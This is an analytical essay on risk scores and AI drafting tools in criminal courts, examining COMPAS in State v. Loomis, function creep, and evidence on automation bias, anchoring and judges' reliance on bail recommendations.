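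A software upgrade can add functions to a tool without changing how judges use it. If a supplier adds a drafting button to a product approved for legal research, function creep begins only when judges start drafting with it.

A tool's growing weight also differs from one judge's overreliance on it, which Svantesson rightly calls a "partially overlapping" risk. A judge who follows every score may seriously harm the defendants before her, but the habit ends when she retires. Growing weight persists after individual judges leave because it is built into the forms, colleagues' expectations and the way lawyers argue.

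### How COMPAS came to sentencing hearings

Wisconsin's use of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a well-documented example of a tool being given a new purpose. Northpointe developed it to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. A COMPAS report has one part on needs, such as housing or drug treatment, and another on risk. The risk part uses bars to show scores from one to ten for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The information comes from the criminal file and an interview.

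At first only probation and parole departments used risk tools of this kind. In 2012 Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS as its statewide instrument. The results then went into presentence investigation reports, which judges already read before passing sentence. The department cautioned in its reports that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison.

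This happened with judges' knowledge. In 2007 the Conference of Chief Justices called for sentencing practices that reduce reoffending. The American Bar Association urged states to adopt risk tools, partly because mixing low-risk offenders with more dangerous ones can make the low-risk offenders more likely to reoffend. But Wisconsin seems to have lacked a rule on using these tools at sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited statutes from Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania and other states that provide for risk assessment at sentencing, but none from Wisconsin. The state's court of appeals approved the practice only in 2015, in *State v. Samsa*, without hearing the constitutional objections. The history therefore fits "no new decision" better than Koops's "imperceptibly".

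### *State v. Loomis*

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

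All three of Loomis's COMPAS scores showed high risk. The prosecutor told the judge that the scores, including the one for pretrial risk, were "factors in determining the appropriate sentence", although the pretrial stage was over. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community, then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". The two consecutive sentences totaled eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision, out of a maximum of seventeen and a half.

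Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment and that judges know very little about how it works, including whether it compares the defendant with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge refused, saying that he had used the scores to corroborate his own findings and that without them the sentence "would have been exactly the same".

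On appeal, Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, for three reasons. He could not check the scores' accuracy because Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret. The scores described groups, although he had a right to an individual sentence. They also took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in July 2016. On accuracy, it noted that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could correct the 21 listed questions and answers, such as the number of his past arrests, but he still could not find out how much each answer contributed to the score. Research on COMPAS was mixed. A New York study had found the recidivism scale satisfactory, while a 2007 review for California's prison department had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among that department's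 inmates. A later California study had found COMPAS reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. Nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin. The justices said they were not in a position to judge the science.

The court accepted that COMPAS can identify a high-risk group but not a particular high-risk person. The corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and failures under supervision would score medium or high for violence even if the offender had never been violent. The court still thought that a score, weighed with other factors, gave a judge more information for an individual sentence. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used an offender's sex. The court held that including it made the predictions more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

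The ruling came with limits on what a judge may do with the score:

| Question at sentencing | May the COMPAS score count? |
|---|---|
| Can a low-risk offender who would otherwise go to prison receive an alternative? | Yes, as one factor |
| Can the offender live safely under supervision in the community? | Yes, but not as the determinative factor |
| What conditions should apply to probation or supervision? | Yes, as one factor |
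| Should the offender go to prison? | No |
| How severe should the sentence be? | No |

The court in Loomis let judges consider a risk score when deciding whether a defendant could live safely under supervision, but not when deciding whether to send him to prison. These limits are difficult to apply together. In Loomis's own case the two questions were practically the same, since the judge sent him to prison by ruling out probation.

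Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. And every presentence report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- the developer has kept the weights secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals
- some studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, lacks a Wisconsin validation study and needs regular updating
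- it was made for corrections and not for sentencing.

The vendor, equivant, welcomed the decision, giving its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* the accurate but incomplete subtitle "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, but this was not a ruling on the merits, so the national constitutional question remained open.

### Can a warning keep a score in its place?

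Loomis's case gives some reason for doubt. His report already carried the department's caution that scores should not determine whether an offender goes to prison, but the judge still named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said the judge had known the tools' limits and had given the score "little or no weight". Its main evidence was the judge's statement that he would have passed the same sentence anyway.

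That statement may well be true. Loomis had a long record, including at least five returns to custody while on parole, and the judge did not believe his account of the shooting. But judges cannot easily know what they would have done without information they had read, and this judge was answering a challenge to his own sentence. An appeal court that accepts such assurances will rarely find that a score was decisive.

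The judge's word "corroborate" is also a problem, because COMPAS risk scores depend largely on criminal history, which the judge had already counted against Loomis. A judge who concludes from a long record that an offender is dangerous learns little from a high score based mostly on that record, but he may still feel surer of his conclusion. A warning about trade secrets or national samples wouldn't alert him to the double counting.

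Two of the justices who joined in the result evidently worried that the ruling gave judges too much freedom in using COMPAS. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to say that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, because her colleagues had used the words interchangeably. Considering a score means weighing it with other things, while relying on it means depending on it. This is the right distinction for tracking a score's growing weight, but she offered no way to tell the two apart except by reading the judge's explanation. Loomis's lawyer had conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. A judge who wants to avoid an appeal therefore has a reason to say less about the score, however much weight he gives it.

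Justice Abrahamson would have gone beyond a printed notice and required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case. That discussion would be harder to produce by habit than a standard paragraph, and it would give appeal courts something to review. But trial judges with full caseloads are unlikely to learn more about how COMPAS works than the justices did. Abrahamson reported that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides about this and received few answers, and that the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

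The best defence of the warnings is that they were not meant to work alone. The majority expected them to help judges decide how much weight a score deserves, and quoted the legal scholar Cecelia Klingele, who argues that people who do not know a tool's limits are likely to misuse it. The warnings also give defence lawyers something authoritative to cite. Together with the list of barred uses, they should guard reasonably well against scores being used for a new purpose, since a lawyer can compare the list with what the judge said.

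The cautions are a weaker defence against growing weight. Because the same five appear on every report, a judge cannot use them to decide how far to discount a particular defendant's score, and nobody can use them to detect whether judges discount scores less each year. The corrections department did something more useful for its own staff by predicting that they would disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases. If that rate later fell to 2%, a supervisor would at least know to ask why. The court cited this figure and said it expected judges to use their discretion too, but it set no such benchmark for them.

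### Is "creep" just a name for changes people dislike?

Koops calls the term "function creep" pejorative, and he opens his article by asking why the gradual expansion of a system's functions should be a concern at all. Someone who calls a change "creep" appears to have condemned it before examining it, and some expansions are improvements. The Wisconsin justices thought so, observing that sentencing judges had often relied on intuition. A score that leads a judge to keep a low-risk offender out of prison benefits that offender, even if nobody designed it for that purpose.

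Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, argues that function creep is the normal way in which algorithmic systems operate. Their makers build them for reuse, he says, so calling each new use an exception wrongly suggests that somebody had the system under control. He also asks who gets to define the "purpose" from which a use departs. One example of function creep that he considers plainly worthwhile is a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that gave patients health risk scores. The researchers used the system in a way its makers had not intended and showed that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients.

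Kornweitz is right that a departure from the original purpose proves nothing by itself. The original purpose may have been a bad one, and in a criminal court it was probably chosen without consulting defendants. But the concept of function creep can still be useful. Because reuse is normal, courts have reason to expect it and decide on it in advance. European data protection law, for instance, restricts the use of personal data for incompatible new purposes.

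Expanding a tool's use is objectionable if nobody with the authority to approve the expansion did so, if there is no evidence that the tool works for the new use, or if the people affected had no real chance to contest it. A court can check each of these without first deciding whether the change is good. An expansion that passes all three checks is hard to criticize as function creep.

COMPAS at sentencing did poorly on all three, but did not fail them completely. Judges approved the practice after it had begun, while ruling on an individual case. Evidence from other states suggested that the scores predicted reoffending moderately well, but it did not show what a prison sentence should achieve, and the court called risk tools "a poor fit" for setting a sentence's length. Loomis could contest his answers but not the formula that produced his score.

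Offenders who expect an interview to be about treatment have good reason to be frank about drugs or the company they keep. If their answers may also help send them to prison, those who suspect this will say less. Using the interview for sentencing can therefore make the data worse for planning treatment.

Svantesson's proposals for ministers would deal with part of the problem. He suggests that anyone who wants to adopt an AI system should have to demonstrate specific benefits and, where there is reason to suspect harm, show that the system is safe. This rule works well when there is a proposal to examine, as there would be if Wisconsin's corrections department had formally asked to send its scores to sentencing judges. But judges can come to give a score more weight without anyone proposing it. The same score appears on the same form at the same kind of hearing, so a defence lawyer has nothing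 new to object to. Svantesson also calls for monitoring throughout a system's life, and Koops, as Kornweitz reports, recommends regular assessments in which those responsible must argue that any change still fits the system's intended purpose. For a bail score, that would mean asking every year or so whether judges still use it in the way the court approved, and the court would need to have recorded what it was approving.

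## The argument that support turns into replacement

If judges can give a tool more weight without anyone proposing it, something other than policy must be pushing them. Legal scholars who doubt that keeping a judge "in the loop" is much of a safeguard have an explanation. It has five premises:

1. The tool handles something that bears on the outcome of the case.
2. Checking its output is harder than it looks, because people read the output as if a person had reasoned to it.
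3. Accepting the output costs the judge less than departing from it.
4. Repeated acceptance weakens the judge's vigilance and skill.
5. The court adapts its staffing, targets and training to the tool, so going back becomes costly.

The conclusion is that the tool's output determines the ruling and the judge only signs it, which is de facto judging. The argument is that this outcome is likely, not certain, and it could occur without all five premises holding. A judge could sign an unread draft in her first week with the software, simply because the draft is hard to check and easy to accept. The claims about lost skill and changed staffing explain why this habit would spread and last.

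### 1. The tool handles something that bears on the outcome

Unlike software that books courtrooms, a risk score, a summary of the evidence or a draft judgment gives a judge something to defer to, because it becomes part of what she weighs.

A risk score can also change which considerations a judge weighs most. It measures only the danger to the public, although a sentence is also supposed to punish, deter and rehabilitate. In *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*, Donohue (2019) warns that an authoritative number may lead judges to focus on public safety alone, which he calls "philosophy anchoring". He considers this a greater threat than a number that gives judges a starting point.

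The premise that AI tools handle things that affect the outcome of a case is easy to accept, but it proves little. Prosecutors, probation officers and law clerks do the same, and nobody says they have replaced the judge.

A court can also avoid the problem by dividing the work. If software transcribes the hearing, everyone in the room can correct the transcript on the spot, and the judge then weighs the testimony alone. But when software drafts the grounds for detaining Daniel and the judge revises them, both contribute to the same task, and it is hard to tell afterwards which parts came from the software and which from the judge.

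### 2. Checking the output is harder than it looks

A judge who reads a clerk's memorandum relies on what she knows about people when deciding how far to trust it. A clerk who handles a difficult point of law well has probably copied the dates correctly, and one who sounds certain has probably checked. Neither inference is safe with software, which may analyse a statute well but leave out a hospital stay recorded in the case file.

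Two experiments suggest that people make such inferences anyway. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices that OpenAI's language model GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimated AI systems' performance relative to their own. They also expected a system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. Neither experiment was about judging, but a judge who has seen an assistant summarise case law perfectly could easily assume that it is good at other tasks too.

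Medicine offers more direct evidence of how professionals handle wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and twelve of the remaining forty were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
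|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half the cases wrong when the suggestion misled them. The experiment exaggerates the practical danger, because deployed systems err much less often than twelve times in forty and no patient depended on the readings. Training may not solve the problem either. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course received advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than the others. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

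Checking also involves different work for different kinds of output. A radiologist can look at the region that the software has marked, but Sánchez suggests that a doctor checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose has to do much the same reasoning as she would to reach one independently. This hypothesis fits draft judgments well, because a judge can find out whether a draft's assessment of the evidence is sound only by weighing the evidence herself.

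#### Anchoring experiments with judges

The experiments on anchoring used lawyers and judges as participants, so applying their results to courts requires less extrapolation. In *Blind or Biased?*, Englich (2006) reviews a series of these experiments from Germany. She and her colleagues worked with legal experts to prepare written criminal cases that included witness statements and expert opinions, then asked participants to pass sentence after seeing a number.

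*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered his demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months. The increase was about a third of the 22-month gap between the two demands.

The researchers then tested a number that participants had no reason to trust. At a conference, they recruited judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience for *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). The participants read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the number was random. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, then chose a sentence. Those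 who saw nine months chose higher sentences.

Some participants may have doubted that the number was random, so the researchers had junior lawyers produce it themselves by rolling dice loaded to give the same two demands. Although 79% of the junior lawyers said the number was irrelevant to their decision, the higher roll led to higher sentences. Englich reports similar effects when a journalist asked judges whether a sentence would be above or below a given figure, and when a spectator shouted out a figure. Experienced judges were as susceptible as junior lawyers, but more certain that they were right.

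These results are good evidence that a proposed sentence can influence a judge who has good reason to ignore it. They also undermine the explanation in the premise. Nobody thinks dice reason like a person, so a number can influence a sentence even when the judge doesn't believe its source reasons that way. Sánchez cites an experiment that supports this point, in which identical wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. The evidence that checking is difficult is therefore stronger than the evidence for the premise's explanation of why.

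Anchoring may be weaker in a real hearing than in a written case with one prominent number, because a judge normally hears from both sides. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* quotes a research synthesis that found that several salient numbers seem to limit anchoring. But Englich found that defence lawyers, apparently without noticing, shift their own recommendations towards the prosecutor's demand, so the defence's number is not an independent correction. Sentences in court files also follow prosecutors' demands, but prosecutors presumably ask for more in worse cases, so the files alone can't show how much of the pattern is due to anchoring.

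How well these findings apply to AI depends on the output. A draft that proposes 16 months for Daniel gives the judge the kind of number the experiments tested. But Englich notes that anchoring depends on whether the number and the judgment concern the same dimension, so there is little reason to expect a risk score of "6, medium" to pull a sentence towards six months. The score would more plausibly influence the judge through the word "medium", or by drawing attention to risk, as Donohue fears.

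The result of a trial of diagnostic reasoning is the hardest to reconcile with the view that professionals simply adopt what fluent software writes. Sánchez reports that 50 physicians worked through complex cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. Median scores were 76% for physicians with access and 74% for those without, while the model alone scored 92%. Physicians with access would have scored far higher if they had copied its answers. Apparently they often failed to use good advice, whereas the argument predicts that they would rely on the software too much. The trial did not measure why, and the physicians chose when to consult the model, unlike a judge who opens a finished draft.

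### 3. Accepting costs less than departing

Suppose Daniel's judge doubts a recommendation to detain him. Departing from it takes time, because she has to read more of the file and write an explanation, which the prosecutor can attack on appeal. If she releases him and he commits another burglary, newspapers can report that she ignored a warning, whereas nobody will know if she detains him when he would have stayed out of trouble.

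Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used bail hearings in Kentucky to test whether a recommendation affects bail decisions apart from the prediction behind it. Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. Between March 2011 and July 2013, it classed 0 to 5 points as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. Albright compared cases in which judges received recommendations with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

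Albright says the results are consistent with recommendations reducing the consequences judges face for mistakes. A judge who releases someone on official advice can point to that advice if the release turns out badly. The results could also arise if judges simply respected the recommendation as expert opinion.

Election campaigns help separate the two explanations because they change the pressure on judges without making the score more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Respect for the tool's expertise does not easily explain this pattern, because that respect should not depend on the electoral calendar. The effect may be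 much weaker outside the United States, where most judges never face voters.

The premise also treats every departure from a tool's advice as risky for the judge. Departing from a risk score can be risky, but in bail decisions that depends on what the tool recommends. When it recommends release, a cautious judge protects herself by detaining the defendant anyway, and following the recommendation is the risky choice unless it protects her enough from blame. This may help explain why a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found little effect on incarceration in Kentucky and Virginia, where the tools had recommended less of it, and why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report high rates of override.

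With a draft judgment, the main burden on the judge is time. Suppose she needs ten minutes to read a draft, an hour and a half to check it against the file and three hours to write her own. If she checks the draft and disagrees with the result, she has used the hour and a half and still has to write most of a judgment. She saves the most time when she agrees with the draft without checking it closely.

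#### The judge as bearer of blame

Courts keep a human in the loop partly so that someone is accountable for mistakes. Software cannot be disciplined or held liable, and a state exercises judicial power through the people it appoints. The arrangement also appeals to developers, because if a judge was responsible for catching an error, much of the blame falls on her rather than on the product.

Nobody may then be accountable for the decision. The judge can deflect some criticism by pointing to the recommendation, and the supplier and the court administration can deflect criticism for introducing the tool by pointing to her signature. *State v. Loomis* came close to this, because once the judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without the score, nobody had to defend the score as a reason for six years in confinement.

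Responsibility can also make people more careful. A judge who expects to answer for a bad draft has a reason to read it. Sánchez explains that doctors may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. Whether the risk of blame leads a judge to check a draft or merely follow it depends on which mistakes other people can see. An appeal court can easily notice an invented precedent, but it will rarely notice that a judge gave an argument too little thought.

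### 4. Repeated acceptance weakens vigilance and skill

Vigilance is the ability to notice rare, unpredictable problems over a long period, while skill is the ability to do the work without help. Either can decline without the other. For example, a judge may still be fully able to write a judgment but no longer read drafts closely enough to see that one is wrong.

Judges might check drafts less carefully as the tool improves, because each check becomes less likely to find an error. If one draft in 20 contains a serious error and a proper check takes an hour, a judge spends an average of 20 hours for each error she finds. If a better product makes such an error in only one draft in 200, she spends 200 hours, though the error harms the defendant just as much.

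Research on people who monitor automated systems supports this worry. Their attention tends to decline over time, especially when the system seems capable. The problem appears to be worst when automation covers only some of their tasks and they have other work to do, as with a judge who has drafts to approve and hearings to conduct.

Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity, the share they detected, fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The readers seem to have been reassured by the absence of a prompt. A summary that omits Daniel's hospital stay could mislead a judge in the same way.

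Still, the group was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many errors. The study also compared assisted with unassisted reading rather than early with late use. It is therefore evidence that people rely on a tool while it is in front of them, but only indirect evidence that months of accepting its output make them less watchful.

#### Two colonoscopy studies

The evidence on skill is more recent and conflicting. Endoscopists look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. According to Sánchez, they measured how often these doctors found an adenoma without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it.

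Before the centres introduced AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so a change in the patients or the season could have contributed.

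A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
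|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but the researchers found no lasting gain after adjusting for differences between patients.

The results conflict less than they seem to. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A loss of skill may therefore fade once the tool is gone. The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a moderate loss. For experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio between the last and first phases was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower bound would mean that the detection rate fell from 28.3% to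 about 23%, a drop not much smaller than the Polish one.

A court that uses AI for some cases and not for others would resemble the Polish centres more than the Norwegian trial. But judging differs in other ways from spotting polyps, which is a quick visual task that a doctor repeats many times a week. A judge who uses a drafting tool still hears witnesses, questions lawyers and rules on objections, so she still uses much of her skill.

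The skill most at risk is probably writing reasons, a process in which judges sometimes discover that the conclusion they had in mind does not hold up. A judge who has written judgments for twenty years may lose little of this skill, but one appointed after the drafting tool arrived may never acquire it. The colonoscopy studies offer little evidence about new judges, since even the members of Norway's inexperienced group had each done at least 100 examinations beforehand. The effect would be hard to measure because courts have no equivalent of the adenoma count.

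### 5. The court adapts, and going back becomes costly

Suppose a court receives 40 cases a week and has ten judges, who each write four judgments a week. A drafting tool raises each judge's output to six. The ministry lets three posts lapse, and the remaining seven judges complete 42 judgments a week. If the court then withdraws the tool because of errors, they complete only 28, and the backlog grows by 12 cases a week, or more than 600 in a year.

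The tool's influence on decisions can grow even if nobody withdraws it. If a court has adapted to the tool by setting a target of six judgments a week, a judge who prefers to write her own and finishes only four will miss the target unless she uses the tool. Training can have a similar effect if new judges learn to edit drafts but not to write judgments from scratch.

This premise has a plausible mechanism but the least evidence of the five. Kentucky's experience supports only part of it. The state has scored defendants for half a century and has changed its formula along the way, which suggests that a court system can replace a particular tool more easily than it can give up scoring. But judges did not follow the recommendations closely even after decades of scoring, so a court may depend on having a tool without letting it determine the result.

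Organisations can also make professionals less receptive to algorithms. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on risk assessment, stresses organisational influences on this resistance, which help explain why AI-based reforms can fail. Even strong constraints on judges can be reversed. Donohue discusses the United States Sentencing Guidelines, detailed instructions that once bound federal judges. In 2005 the Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Booker* that the guidelines had to be optional, although they were a rulebook rather than software, and loosening them took a constitutional ruling.

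### Risk scores and draft judgments compared

The premises apply quite differently to the two outputs that matter most in criminal courts.

| Premise | Risk score | Draft judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Bears on the outcome | Strongly at bail, less at sentencing | Strongly, and it supplies the reasons too |
| Hard to check | Partly: the judge can verify the facts entered, but perhaps not the weights | Strongly: she must redo the weighing to find an omission |
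| Cheaper to accept | Depends on whether the tool advises release or detention | Usually, because disagreeing means rewriting |
| Weakens vigilance and skill | Little: she still hears the case and gives reasons | Plausibly, if reading replaces weighing and writing |
| Court adapts | Through forms and the staff who prepare scores | Through staffing, targets and training |

A draft judgment plausibly satisfies all five premises, whereas a risk score fully satisfies only the one about bearing on the outcome, and mainly at bail. The modest effects of risk scores on judges are therefore less reassuring about drafts than they first appear. They show that judges don't defer to every official recommendation, but a judge who overrides a score has to change only one consideration, while a judge who rejects a draft loses most of a finished piece of work.

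The evidence is more direct for scores than for drafts. Albright and the election study examined real bail decisions that judges made with scores. For drafts, the argument relies on studies of radiologists, endoscopists and judges sentencing in hypothetical shoplifting cases. The anchoring experiments are the closest match, but they concern only the length of the sentence, not whether a judge adopts someone else's findings and reasons.

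### Is unacknowledged delegation worse than open delegation?

Some legal scholars go further and argue that if a tool is going to decide cases anyway, it would be better to acknowledge this in law. A legislature that openly let software decide would have to pass a statute and would probably demand rigorous testing. When a court introduces the software as decision support, it relies on the promise of human oversight instead of those safeguards, so weaker tools get adopted. If that oversight fails, an inferior tool decides defendants' cases, and the promise of oversight gives them a false sense of security.

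*Loomis* is good evidence that courts accept weaker tools for advising judges than they would for replacing them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS at sentencing without a local validation study, partly because, in Donohue's summary, the score merely guided the discretion of a human decision-maker. The court would almost certainly have refused to let the same score impose a sentence. The limited accuracy of pretrial tools supports the same point. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS, which scored between 0.64 and 0.73 at separating people who fail from people who do not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That accuracy may be useful to a judge, but few legislators would vote to jail people on such a score alone.

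In medicine, hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns doctors of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors were free to ignore every alert, but because each saw one patient at a time, none could see how badly the model performed overall. Judges who receive an AI draft or score in one case at a time also can't see how well the system performs overall.

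This doesn't necessarily make the defendant worse off. If a tool good enough for open delegation erred in 5% of cases and a tool approved only as support erred in 15%, a judge using the weaker tool would have to catch two-thirds of its errors for defendants to do equally well. If she caught 45.5% of them, as the very experienced radiologists did, about 8% of decisions would still be wrong. If she also wrongly changed 2% of the correct outputs, she would have to catch about 78% of the errors to match the better tool.

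*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This favours openly delegating the decision to the algorithm if predictive accuracy is all that matters. But a judge may have reasons for a decision, such as a defendant's sick child, that a measure of predictive accuracy treats as irrelevant. The finding also counts against the claim that judges merely sign off on the algorithm's recommendations, since these judges were departing from them.

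The calculation depends entirely on the assumption that open delegation would bring a better tool. If both arrangements used the tool that errs in 15% of cases, even a distracted judge would reduce the number of errors, provided that she corrected more than she introduced. Legislators short of money might openly approve a mediocre tool, particularly for minor offences.

A more dependable advantage of openness is that people can challenge what they can see. The sentencing guidelines openly bound judges until a constitutional challenge ended their mandatory force. Loomis lost his challenge to the use of COMPAS partly because the tool was advisory.

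The claim about false security also depends on the assumption that oversight usually fails, which the five premises were meant to establish. Judges frequently override risk scores, which makes the assumption doubtful for those tools. It is more plausible for draft judgments, but unproven. *Judges-in-the-loop* reaches the narrower conclusion that supervising high-risk decision support is too big a task for judges alone, which does not depend on oversight usually failing.

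Scholars who consider unacknowledged delegation to AI the worst arrangement can still reject open delegation, because a court can also choose not to use the tool. For tasks in which the judge's contribution cannot be separated from the software's, they would have courts choose either the judge or the software, even if that means prohibiting AI for part of the judge's work.

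## What judges do with risk scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They found that judges often override the scores and saw no sign that judges use them as a shortcut. If a tool is replacing judges' own judgment, we would expect them to follow its recommendations in nearly every case, or at least more closely over time. Researchers can test both predictions for risk scores because courts record the score and the ruling.

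Much of the evidence on how risk scores affect judges' decisions is weak. One analysis pooled 22 observational studies, which typically compare a court's decisions before and after it adopts a tool. The odds of incarceration with a tool were 0.63 times the odds without one, which would cut an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A court that adopts a risk tool may already have decided to jail fewer people, so the tool may not explain the drop.

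Laboratory experiments avoid this problem and show small effects. In one, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In another, participants who received advice predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. No participant was deciding whether to jail a real person, so the studies of real courts deserve more weight.

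### How far a score moves the decision

The most rigorous test of how judges use risk scores was a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* as what they believe was the first such trial of an algorithmic risk score in real hearings. At a defendant's first hearing in the county, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides whether to release them on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, or require cash bail.

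Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every case, but passed it on only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk issued the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The printout gave two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime. It also included a flag for violence and a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail.

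*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives counts for 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The percentages below are calculated from these counts.

| | Commissioner did not see the recommendation | Commissioner saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Granted a signature bond when the tool recommended one | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
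| Set cash bail when the tool recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Agreed with the tool overall | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bonds in total | 705 (75%) | 705 (74%) |

The counts show that commissioners matched 70% of the tool's recommendations without seeing them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give this figure as the rate for commissioners who had the tool. Seeing the recommendations raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 10). Commissioners who saw them still rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail.

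Commissioners moved towards bail for defendants whom the tool flagged and towards release for the others. These shifts cancelled out, so the last row of the table shows 705 signature bonds in each group. An administrator who watched only the total would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

The shift was much larger than average for some defendants. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results for the county. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 58% received a signature bond when the commissioner lacked the score and 45% when the commissioner had it. With the score, about 13 more people in every 100 in that group had to find money to get out of jail, in most cases for bail of $500 or less.

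In Virginia, too, risk scores have influenced sentencing and met resistance. In 2002 the state introduced a score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences whose sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. It set a cut-off meant to identify the 25% with the lowest risk. If an offender scores below it, a probation officer or prosecutor ticks a box on the front of the worksheet marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The judge may then choose probation or a shorter term and still comply with the guidelines.

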